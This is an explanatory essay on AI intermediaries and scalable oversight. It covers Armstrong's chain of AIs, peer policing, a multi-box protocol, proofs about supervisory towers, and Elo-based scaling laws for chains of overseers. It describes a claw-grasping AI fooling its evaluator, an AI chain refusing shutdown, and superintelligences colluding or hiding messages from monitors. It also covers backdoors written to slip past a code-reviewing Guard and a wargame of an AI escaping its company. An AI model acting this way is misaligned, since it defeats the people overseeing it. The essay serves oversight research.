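# AI intermediaries between people and a more capable AI: the proposals and their difficulties

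## What an AI intermediary would do, and why people want one

An AI intermediary is an AI system that carries messages between people and a more capable AI, explains its results to them, or monitors it. Suppose the head of a regional power company has asked a very capable AI for a plan to rebuild the grid after a storm. The plan has several thousand switching steps and is based on a model of the network that neither she nor her engineers can follow. She must approve or reject it by evening. A second AI, less capable but familiar to her staff, has read the plan and sent her a two-page summary, on which she will base her decision. In it, the second AI explains what the plan does and in what order, and flags one step, a six-hour outage at a hospital, for which it found no reason.

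The stronger system is the central AI. It is the most capable system in the arrangement, and people cannot adequately question or check it by themselves. The system that wrote the two pages is the intermediary.

### Three jobs and three arrangements

An intermediary can do three different jobs. A relay passes messages on unchanged, so the question about the hospital reaches the central AI word for word, and the answer comes back the same way. A translator puts what the central AI knows or computes into terms people understand, which means changing the words and usually leaving things out. A watcher observes the central AI and reports or warns. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a language model that only watches. It reads the conversation between a person and another model that may be working against her. After each turn it can send her a private note, but it can't block the other model's messages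 or talk to it.

Each job can go wrong in a different way. An intermediary that relays instructions can ruin one by changing a single word. A translator can mislead even if every sentence it writes is true. A watcher can fail by not reporting a problem, which looks to the person the same as having no problem to report.

The simplest arrangement is a single intermediary, as at the power company. Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain in 2007, with several intermediaries in order of capability, each vouching for the next one up. The company's engineers would question a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would question a stronger one, and so on up to the planner. In a reporting hierarchy, many systems report to a few, which report to a person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compare this to a large corporation.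 The chief executive cannot manage thousands of employees, so she meets a few managers, reads summaries written for her level of understanding, and can request reports from further down. AI systems would fill the middle-management posts. If every supervisor can handle ten subordinates, three layers cover a thousand workers and four cover ten thousand.

A chain breaks one large difference in ability into small steps. A hierarchy does little to address that difference, but it lets one person oversee far more work.

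### Why people cannot simply check the work themselves

The capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and whoever has to judge it. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, point to chess and Go, where experts already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves. They also describe an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and was much easier. Nobody had programmed it to do this, but its reward depended on the approval of an evaluator who could see only what the camera showed.

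People can also lose track of work they would understand, because there is too much of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. The best measurements come from programming. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. The share of changes the company later had to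 reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though that measure misses slower damage.

Speed makes the problem worse. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch AI agents' errors, so someone has to supervise the agents while they work. But a person who gets a stream of approval requests tires and eventually approves them by reflex, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation".

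AI companies already use AI to review work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they take effect, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In a retrospective test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service, all of which engineers had missed. OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most advanced models, internally before its public release. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who writes as "roon" and who described having "no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output.

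Scalable oversight, the research field that deals with these difficulties, develops methods for weaker judges, human or AI, to supervise stronger AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions of it, which match the two reasons for wanting an intermediary. One, from Amodei and co-authors (2016), is about making good use of limited human oversight. The other, from Bowman and co-authors (2022), is about supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. In debate, one of the field's main methods, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Other methods split a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer. Much of this work aims to produce a signal for training a model, whereas the head of the power company needs help with a decision tonight. Ordinary AI code review is already in use without such a theory behind it, but Bodkin and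 colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

### Is judging easier than producing?

An intermediary weaker than the central AI can help only if judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it. A hard sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. Anyone who can check solutions can also find one by proposing candidates and testing each, but this may take impossibly long. Computer scientists call the question of whether some cleverer method could always avoid the search P versus NP, and most believe that none can.

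*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay in defence of OpenAI's research strategy, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in everyday life too. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and football crowds can see who is winning. Its most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than a thousand hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random would agree on more than 60% of them.

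Language models show the same asymmetry. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that they can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match its quality. A useful intermediary needs this ability. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on difficult mathematics and compared the share of steps each model got right with the share of its own steps that it judged accurately. The models consistently scored higher at judging, except on a few problems. But a model that marked every step "correct" would score the same at judging as at solving, so the comparison sets a low bar.

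Even a mediocre judge has some value. Suppose a judge scores N candidate answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and its scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality. Under the usual statistical assumptions, its expected gain is ρ · E[max_N], where E[max_N] is the expected gain of a perfect judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) supports this with a simulation in which a judge with a correlation of 0.5, choosing among 4,096 candidates, achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

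The formula assumes that nobody has shaped the candidates to score well with the judge. A system trained against a judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites measurements from 2023 in which the judge's scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. It argues that only formal domains, such as mathematical proof, program execution and the rules of games, have judges that remain reliable under such training and take few resources to run.

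For some tasks, checking is harder than doing even without an adversary. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* concedes that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. The comparison with P versus NP is also selective, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. And a reviewer who doesn't dare run a suspicious program may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find the flaw someone has hidden in it.

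A good partial reply to this objection is that a watcher could search for flaws and leave the person to check what it finds. Proving that a program has no security holes is very hard, but confirming a particular hole is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. In the opening example, the engineers cannot verify the whole plan, but they can look into one unexplained outage at one hospital. This helps only with the flaws that a watcher finds and chooses to report.

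### The reporter is an agent too

A car owner takes her car to a garage, and the mechanic tells her that the gearbox needs replacing. She is the principal, the party for whom the work is done, and he is the agent, who has his own information and possibly his own aims. Only he knows the state of the gearbox, and he earns more if he replaces it. This is the principal-agent problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its costs using economists' standard account, from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 work. The owner spends money on monitoring, such as a second opinion, and the mechanic spends money on reassurance, such as a guarantee. Whatever still goes wrong is the residual loss.

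The problem can arise without dishonesty. Differing aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for it, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). Even if their aims differ, an owner who could see everything the mechanic sees could in theory write a contract under which honest work paid best. And a mechanic who wants only what the owner wants may still fit an expensive new gearbox because he does not know that she is selling the car next month.

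Writers on AI disagree about how much of this carries over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own and goes wrong because its instructions are incomplete or its information differs from the principal's. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) allows for AI agents that report selectively to advance their own goals. The disagreement matters for choosing a remedy, but it matters less to the head of the power company, who cannot tell by looking at the plan whether it is wrong for either reason.

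Suppose the car owner hires an inspector to check on the mechanic. She doesn't know whether the inspector actually looked under the car or whether the garage pays him a commission. She depends less on the mechanic, but she now depends on the inspector too. With the two-page report, people at the power company must likewise trust the reporter as well as the system it reports on. Critch and Krueger, who favour AI middle managers as a research direction, admit that it is unclear how to ensure that such reports reflect reality rather than offer "rationalizations".

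Experiments on "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge questions it, show how much harm a misleading adviser can do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a single consultant than with two debaters. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The experimenters assigned the false answers, so these results don't show how often an adviser would mislead unprompted.

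Adding an intermediary makes sense only if people can trust it more easily than they can trust the central AI. The main reason to hope they can is that a weaker system with a narrow job is easier to test, although it is also easier to fool.

### Four questions for any proposal

1. Can the intermediary understand the central AI? A watcher that cannot follow the network model can still notice an odd outage, but it will miss whatever looks normal at its own level.
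2. Does the message arrive unaltered? Channel integrity is the property that a message arrives as sent, from the sender it names, with nothing added or removed. It matters in both directions, because the power company's "no" has to reach the central AI as a "no". A translator cannot keep the wording, so for it the test is whether the sense survives.
3. Whose interest does the intermediary serve? The worst case is collusion, in which the intermediary and the system it reports on act together against the people they serve. An intermediary may also simply share the central AI's blind spots, with much the same effect on the report.
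4. Can people check any of this themselves? If they cannot, they hold the answers to the other three questions on trust.

No superintelligent central AI exists on which to test the answers. AI systems already outperform people at particular tasks. In a test that Anthropic runs on each new model, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. But no current system is beyond human questioning in every area, so experimenters use two existing models as stand-ins, with the weaker one playing the supervisor or the adviser. Because the experimenters know the right answers, they can count the mistakes, which nobody could do with a real central AI.

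Its weakness is that the capability gap between two present models may be much smaller than the gap between an intermediary and a central AI. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises research showing that weaker models can judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap grows too large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which success rates fell under every protocol as the overseen system grew stronger. A good result with today's pairs is thus evidence about a gap of that size, and the change in success rates as the gap widens is better evidence about a central AI than any single success rate.

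## Armstrong's chain of AIs, each vouching for the next

In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposed that people could guide an AI vastly more intelligent than themselves through a chain of AIs, each slightly more capable than the one below it. He announced the method on 11 March 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, and asked above all for help with the section that listed the ways he could be wrong. His link to the full paper no longer opens, so only the announcement and other people's summaries remain. The fullest summary, the wiki entry *AGI Chaining* by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, dates the paper to 2007. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.

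Armstrong assumed that an AI can improve itself, that the result will be far beyond anything people can imagine, and that it will have a basic understanding of humans and their language. He admitted that the idea of people guiding such a machine "seems ridiculous", but argued that they could do it.

### How the chain grows

People start with an AI slightly above their own level, simple enough for them to examine and decide whether to trust. That AI then builds the next one. Alex_Altair explained in early versions of *AGI Chaining* that the first AI improves a copy of itself and stays at its own level, so that it can keep talking to the people who made it. It examines the copy and tells them whether to trust it. The copy builds and examines a third AI, and so on up to the central AI, which Armstrong calls the "GodAI".

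Armstrong's method keeps every earlier version of the AI running, and each one can still talk to the versions directly above and below it in the chain. In the more familiar picture of self-improvement, a single AI rewrites itself until its makers can no longer understand the program.

The argument has the form of a proof by induction. People can trust the first AI, and if they can trust one AI in the chain, they can trust the next, because the one they trust has examined it. So they can trust the central AI. The conclusion depends on people being able to trust the first AI and on the second premise holding at every link.

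The central AI needs consent from the bottom of the chain before it may act, and Alex_Altair counts this requirement among the method's inefficiencies. At the power company, the plan for the grid would pass down through every link, any of which could object, and the switching could begin only after the head of the company agreed.

### What the people at the bottom decide

Armstrong meant the chain to settle which moral system the central AI should follow. The central AI works out the likely consequences of a candidate moral system, and people judge whether they could accept those consequences.

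Suppose the candidate is a rule to satisfy as many human preferences as possible. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, that a machine with that rule might modify people's brains to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. Someone who had thought the rule harmless would reject it on hearing this. People could then amend the rule and send it back up the chain for another forecast.

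This division of labour rests on Armstrong's view that people are clueless about predicting the consequences of certain decisions but skilled at judging whether those consequences are sound. His view applies to ethics the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. A weakness here is that people see only a description of the consequences, which the central AI composed and every link below it restated in simpler terms.

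A short description of an AI's premises can hide their consequences. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat an example that Armstrong later gave with his Oxford colleagues Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. An AI holds the reasonable-sounding premise that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly, for the sake of some other good, if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. If the AI can redefine its units of time, the premise lets it kill almost anyone. People who had approved the premise would not have understood what they were approving. The chain helps only if some AI between them and the central AI notices the trick and reports it.

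Judges may also approve by reflex because they trust the AI, not only because they are tired. The survey recounts a warning about APACHE, a program that advises doctors: as the profession comes to trust it, doctors may start to act on its recommendations automatically and find them harder to challenge. A central AI with a long record of sensible forecasts could acquire the same authority.

Armstrong calls the procedure "political and imperfect". It is political because the outcome depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it, so much depends on who those people are. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the same difficulty with a related scheme by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, in which people and AIs explore possible futures together until they find one that everyone can live with. In a large group, anyone whose situation would get worse can block the agreement. The procedure is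 imperfect because Armstrong wanted a "suitably great" moral system that would not kill everybody, rather than the best possible one.

### When a link fails, and what the method costs

The summary by TerminalAwareness and colleagues includes instructions for when the chain fails. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another AI is untrustworthy, the chain gathers diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves in an untrustworthy way. If the chain refuses to be shut down and can enforce its refusal, people can only negotiate and hope.

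The chain may also fail repeatedly, or reach a level at which an AI reports that the links below are slowing it down too much for further progress. People would still have some safe research from the attempt, and could either accept the limit or accept an AI they cannot trust. Armstrong considered it a strength that the method does not fail catastrophically if the top AI turns out to have limited intelligence.

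All these instructions depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. If the chain breaks and nobody notices, the summary offers no remedy and concludes that "we're probably doomed". The chain's structure creates this danger, because every assurance about the higher links reaches people through the lower ones. If the fourth link is dishonest, or the fifth has fooled it, people go on hearing that all is well.

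According to TerminalAwareness and colleagues, Armstrong conceded that the method is slow even when it works. Each AI may improve on its creator only as far as the creator can still understand it. Supervision at every level takes time, and every restart begins with an AI that people can understand. He also thought the chain unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from people's current values. A chain built in 1750, for example, would have learned from a world in which slavery was legal almost everywhere.

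Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed a goal meant to avoid this last limit. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Armstrong argued that even this would not be enough to make an AI friendly. His own method doesn't require defining an idealised humanity, but it has to consult people as they are.

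Slowness is a greater disadvantage when there are competitors. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the economist James Miller that developers become more likely to take risks as their number grows, because each reasons that if it doesn't take a risk, another might. A group whose central AI waits for consent from the bottom of the chain may lose to one whose AI doesn't wait.

### The bottom link and other objections

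Sotala and Yampolskiy raise several objections to the proposal, and note that Armstrong admitted it had problems. One is that communication could break down somewhere along the chain. Short steps help a little, because two AIs of similar ability should have less to simplify for each other than a central AI and a person would. But more steps mean more retellings, and each can drop or distort something, as later experiments on relayed messages have found. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom later suggested mixing questions with known answers in among the real ones, a check that would suit a chain well. A wrong answer would reveal a fault, though not which link had caused it, and an AI that recognised the test questions would not be caught.

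Another objection is that each AI in the chain may be unable to judge the mind of a smarter successor, which is a smaller version of the difficulty people face with the central AI. Armstrong answers that each improvement is limited and that the judge built the system it is judging. An engineer can understand a calculator that multiplies far faster than she does, because she knows how it works. This answer holds to the extent that each AI designs its successor. If an AI only trains its successor and finds out afterwards what the successor has learned, having made it gives little insight.

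Making the steps smaller also makes the chain longer. If a chain depends on twenty judgments, each correct 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all twenty are correct only about 82% of the time. Researchers have since begun to measure how often such chains succeed.

The survey's most serious objection is that creating a trusted first link, on which the rest of the chain depends, is "not necessarily any easier than creating a trustworthy superintelligence". A system only slightly above human level can already hide things from the people examining it. If they approve one that is subtly dishonest, the mistake passes up the chain and is endorsed at each link.

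Armstrong has a better reply to this than the survey suggests. In an undated abstract for an Oxford seminar, which appears to describe the same method, Armstrong writes that an incremental approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". A friendly AI would have to know what is good for humanity, whereas the first link in the chain only has to report honestly on its successor and stop when told, because people will make the moral judgements later. People also have two advantages with the first link that they would not have with a superintelligence. They can test it on questions they can answer themselves, and if it fails, they are dealing with an opponent of roughly their own ability.

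Still, honesty is hard to establish, because an AI that behaves honestly only while people are examining it would pass the same tests as an honest one. The reply shows that a trusted bottom link is probably easier to achieve than a trusted superintelligence, but it leaves open whether anyone can achieve one.

The survey also objects that the chain replaces one safe AI with "a multi-system, and possibly more difficult, version of the same problem". The chain does create several problems, and people have to solve all of them because each link depends on the one before it. Armstrong could answer that the problems are small and similar, so a method for checking one step might work for the next. But if judging a slightly smarter AI is nearly as hard as judging a vastly smarter one, the chain multiplies the work and gains nothing.

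### Peers in place of a ladder

Other writers proposed that AIs of similar ability watch one another. J. Storrs Hall expected a great variety of AIs, in which those designed to be moral would keep the unsafe ones in check. Goertzel and Pitt proposed a community of AIs of roughly equal intelligence that police each other. If one began to "go off the rails", the others could stop it. No member has to judge a mind much smarter than itself, and one bad member does not compromise the others, unlike in a chain, where a bad link compromises every link above it.

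Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that policing protects people against a single deviant AI, but not if most of the AIs share flawed programming. The AIs might then unite against humans rather than against the misbehaving AI. They conclude that such proposals are ways of implementing an AI's internal safety, not a substitute for it. They add that a network a hundred times more intelligent than any human network could still meet an AI too sophisticated for it.

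Armstrong's chain ends with a person, but Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, removes people from the checking because he considers them too slow, possibly unable to follow the proofs, and open to trickery. Several superintelligences, built to differ greatly from one another, each sit in an isolated "box". They modify themselves step by step until one believes that it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims people intend. It then submits a proof of this through a shared, auditable interface. The others declare the proof valid or point out a flaw, without seeing one another's verdicts. They use the same procedure to vote on requests for self-modification. If the others catch a system hiding a message in a submission, it is terminated at once.

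A superintelligence earns reputation by giving correct verdicts. It leaves its box once its reputation is high and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof. After the first release, a released system also audits each later candidate.

No person decides which verdicts are correct, so the protocol looks for the largest group of superintelligences that keep agreeing with one another, the "consistent group", and treats its majority vote as the truth. Negozio illustrates the reasoning with students who miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Truthful students will agree, while liars who have not prepared an answer will guess.

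The mathematics is simple. An honest superintelligence gives the right verdict except for random errors, which it makes at some rate ε below one half. Two honest ones agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at a rate of

1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂.

If two honest AIs each err 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of items. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on only 50%. As the number of items grows, the two rates become easier to tell apart, and the probability of identifying exactly the honest group approaches 1. With ten superintelligences and error rates of 10%, about 180 items are enough to guarantee 99% confidence under the formula.

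The protocol depends almost entirely on the 50% assumption, which describes dishonesty poorly. Liars can agree without communicating if they share a simple policy. Suppose that four of the ten superintelligences are honest and six approve every proof they see. The six always agree with one another, so they form the largest consistent group. The protocol then treats their vote as the truth, and the honest four lose reputation each time they reject a bad proof. The six also share a motive, because Negozio assumes that all the superintelligences want to get out. A superintelligence that judged honestly except in a few decisive cases would also agree with its honest peers far more than half the time.

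Negozio argues that undetected hidden messages are harmless because nobody has received them, but overlooks messages that only the intended recipient notices. That recipient must then choose between a large reward for reporting the message and whatever the sender is offering. Negozio also doesn't say how to build superintelligences that differ enough from one another, or boxes that can contain them, and acknowledges that keeping many of them raises the chance that at least one escapes.

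Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more modest proposal, also from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in which people put the same problem to several different kinds of AI. Inconsistent answers are a possible sign of deception, though consistent answers may prove little. People could add this to a chain by having two unrelated AIs examine each link. A break would then go unnoticed only if both AIs failed in the same way.

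### Can a tower of supervisors certify its members?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims to prove that no arrangement of AIs supervising AIs can produce a guarantee of alignment. The proof starts from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as being safe, no single procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

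No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, because it could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible. Given any program X, one can write a new program that runs X and, if X stops, then does something known to be safe. If X never stops, the new program never reaches the safe action, which counts here as failing the safety requirement. The new program is therefore safe exactly when X stops, so checking its safety would reveal whether X stops.

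Gumbau Mezquita then considers AIs that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, whether a program will keep its safety status through its next rewrite is also a property of what it does, so no procedure can determine this for every program either. The main condition is that the rewriting turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

In a supervisory tower, one AI supervises the AI that people want to control, another AI supervises that supervisor, and so on. The argument is that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises to judge everything a general AI might do. According to the theorem, if every supervisor can compute whatever a computer can compute, and rewrites itself in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, then no algorithm can certify in advance that a supervisor will keep supervising correctly. Adding another level doesn't solve the problem, because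 the new supervisor can't be certified either. This leaves an uncertified AI at the top of any finite tower, and the same problem recurs at every level of an infinite one.

In Armstrong's chain, by contrast, weaker AIs judge stronger ones. For that case, Gumbau Mezquita argues separately that a supervisor that looks only at a fixed, limited set of situations will miss a change that makes a difference only in other situations. So an overseer is either too weak to see every violation or too strong for anyone to certify.

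The proof of the theorem about towers has an invalid step from "no procedure can decide this for all supervisors" to "nobody can certify this supervisor". Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a particular program can still be proved safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program which adds one to its input will never delete a file.

A small example shows the gap. Suppose a rewriting rule leaves a program unchanged if it answers "1" to a certain question and disables it otherwise. The rule meets the theorem's conditions as long as some safe program gives a different answer. Yet anyone can certify that the rule will leave a supervisor that answers "1" unchanged.

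Gumbau Mezquita also describes several ways around these limits, each of which gives up some capability, speed or certainty. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's structure, such as its size, so engineers can check those. If they allow an AI only a small, fixed set of modifications, the result about rewriting may not apply. They can also require an AI to attach to each action a proof of safety that a simple checker can verify quickly, but the AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Exhaustive checking of one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but may be hopeless in practice. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

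Armstrong's chain uses one of these solutions. Each AI stays at its own level and builds a successor instead of rewriting itself, and the successor is not allowed to exceed what its creator can understand. These rules restrict the chain to systems that someone can check, but Armstrong conceded that they make growth slow.

The proof behind the argument about weak supervisors assumes that a supervisor judges its successor only by the behaviour it observes. A supervisor that can read its successor's design does not have to observe every case, just as nobody has to try every number to see what "add one" does. Present AI systems consist largely of learned numbers that nobody can read in this way, so their supervisors rely heavily on tests. To show how tests can fail, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that, at every stage of its development, has passed every test so far and violates the requirement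 on the next case. He does not suggest that such a system is likely to arise by accident, but an AI seeking its supervisor's approval while pursuing other goals would have a reason to behave like one.

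## How often a chain of AI overseers succeeds

People can estimate how often an AI overseer will do its job, even if nobody can certify it in advance. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models catch other models that are working against them, and used the results to predict how often a chain of overseers would succeed. Earlier claims about chains of AIs mostly lacked numbers. Other dangerous technologies already have numerical standards. For example, US authorities require a nuclear reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

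Engels and colleagues call such a chain "nested scalable oversight". A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model that people don't yet trust. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model counts as trusted and oversees the next one, and so on up to the central AI. Armstrong's chain has the same structure, but each AI also builds its successor.

### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

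The method borrows Elo ratings from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If an overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the AI it oversees wins 50% of the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9.1%. These chances depend only on the difference in ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change them.

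In these games the overseer is the "Guard", and the system trying to get past it is the "Houdini". Each model has two ratings per game, one for each role, since a model that is good at spotting lies may be bad at telling them. The researchers had every model play Guard against every model playing Houdini, then chose the ratings that best fitted the observed win rates.

They also needed a measure of general capability, so they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *JudgeArena* (2026) explains how such votes become Elo ratings. A statistical model gives each AI a strength, chosen so that the difference between two AIs' strengths predicts how often people prefer one's answer to the other's on a random prompt. Rescaling the strengths puts them on the scale used for chess ratings.

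The central hypothesis of Engels and colleagues links this general score, g, to a model's rating in a particular role, E:

- E = E₁ if g is below a threshold g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play at all, like a toddler at chess, and a little more general capability doesn't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, more capability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers call this curve a "double ReLU", after a common neural network function that is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line.

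The researchers checked the shape of the curve on a version of Nim, an old counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then landing on 6, 11 and 16. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played one another. The results showed both plateaus with a rise between them, and the upper plateau began where models had found the winning strategy. The weaker models fit the curve less well. The curve can therefore describe a game with a known perfect strategy, but nobody knows such a strategy for overseeing a deceptive AI, or where the upper plateau would be for that task.

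### The four games

Engels and colleagues used 14 models, with Arena scores ranging from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of ChatGPT-4o). They ran most of the games between February and April 2025. One model did not play Debate, and another did not play Wargames.

**Mafia** is a party game in which five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one hidden Mafia member (the Houdini). Each night the Mafia member removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk for three rounds and vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, who wins if only one villager is left.

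In **Debate**, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The Guard judges the debate and wins by choosing the correct answer. The main results use 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

**Backdoor Code** begins with a working program. The Houdini changes the program so that it still passes its normal tests but gives a wrong answer to one input that the Houdini has chosen. The Houdini has up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor and loses if they all fail. Otherwise, the Guard inspects the code five times, without the comments, and the Houdini loses if the Guard flags the code in a majority of the inspections.

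**Wargames** is a story in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, OpenMind. The AI is the Houdini, and the company's monitoring system is the Guard. In each of five simulated months, both submit five actions to a narrator, which determines what happens. At the end, the narrator states whether the AI escaped. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each pair of models played 50 times.

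The ratings rose with general capability at different speeds, and these speeds largely determine what a chain can do.

| Game | Guard's gain from general capability | Houdini's gain | Predicted success of the best chain across 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | clear | clear, but smaller | 13.5% |
| Debate | clear | almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | small | large | 10.0% |
| Wargames | clear | almost none | 9.4% |

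The debaters' flat line is less encouraging than it looks, because a more capable model argues better for both the honest and the dishonest side. A central AI that wanted to mislead its judge would have no reason to supply a good opponent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Backdoor Code looks worst for oversight, since attackers gain more from intelligence than defenders do. But the more capable Houdinis were only better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them. That advantage should run out once a model can write a working backdoor every time, so extending the trend in a straight line may overstate how well future attackers will do, unless still stronger models also learn to hide their changes. The game also has a flaw that favors the Guard. As the researchers describe it, the Guard judges only programs that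 contain a backdoor, so it could win every time by flagging everything, whereas a watcher at the power company that objected to every switching step would be useless.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the central AI is 400 points above the first trusted overseer. That overseer could supervise the central AI directly, or it could supervise an intermediate model 200 points above it, which would then supervise the central AI. Each of these two steps is easier than direct supervision, but both have to succeed.

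If the steps are independent, the chain's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Engels and colleagues calculate this product for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and choose the number that gives the highest result. The formula becomes simple if a point of general capability adds one point to both ratings. Call the total gap D, and let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning how far a model's rating as Guard exceeds its rating as Houdini. Then every step has the same chance of success, and

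P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))ⁿ.

More steps make D/n smaller, which helps each overseer, but they also raise the exponent n, which lowers the chain's chance of success. The table illustrates the formula for a gap of 400 points. Its numbers do not come from any experiment.

| Steps | No overseer advantage | 300-point advantage at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41% |
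| 3 | 3.2% | 38% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33% |

Without an advantage, an overseer wins half its games against a system of its own general level and fewer against a more capable one. Each step in the chain therefore succeeds less than half the time, and adding steps lowers the chain's success rate. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. With a 300-point advantage, an overseer beats a system of its own level 85% of the time. Adding one intermediary then raises the chain's success rate, but adding a second lowers it, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of making each step easier.

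If the overseers' advantage is only 100 points, a second step doesn't help: one step across the same gap succeeds 15% of the time, and two steps succeed 13% of the time. If the total gap is below about 240 points, one step succeeds more often than two, however large the advantage. Larger gaps favour longer chains. When overseers have a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the total gap. This is about one step for every 174 points, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

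In the actual games, Guards and Houdinis benefit from general capability at different rates, so the advantage changes along the chain. If Guards gain more, as in Mafia, the upper steps are easier than the lower ones, and the best number of steps grows with the capability gap. If Houdinis gain more, the upper steps are harder. As a result, in Backdoor Code two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for smaller and larger gaps. Either way, the chain cannot succeed more often than its first step, where the weakest overseer plays.

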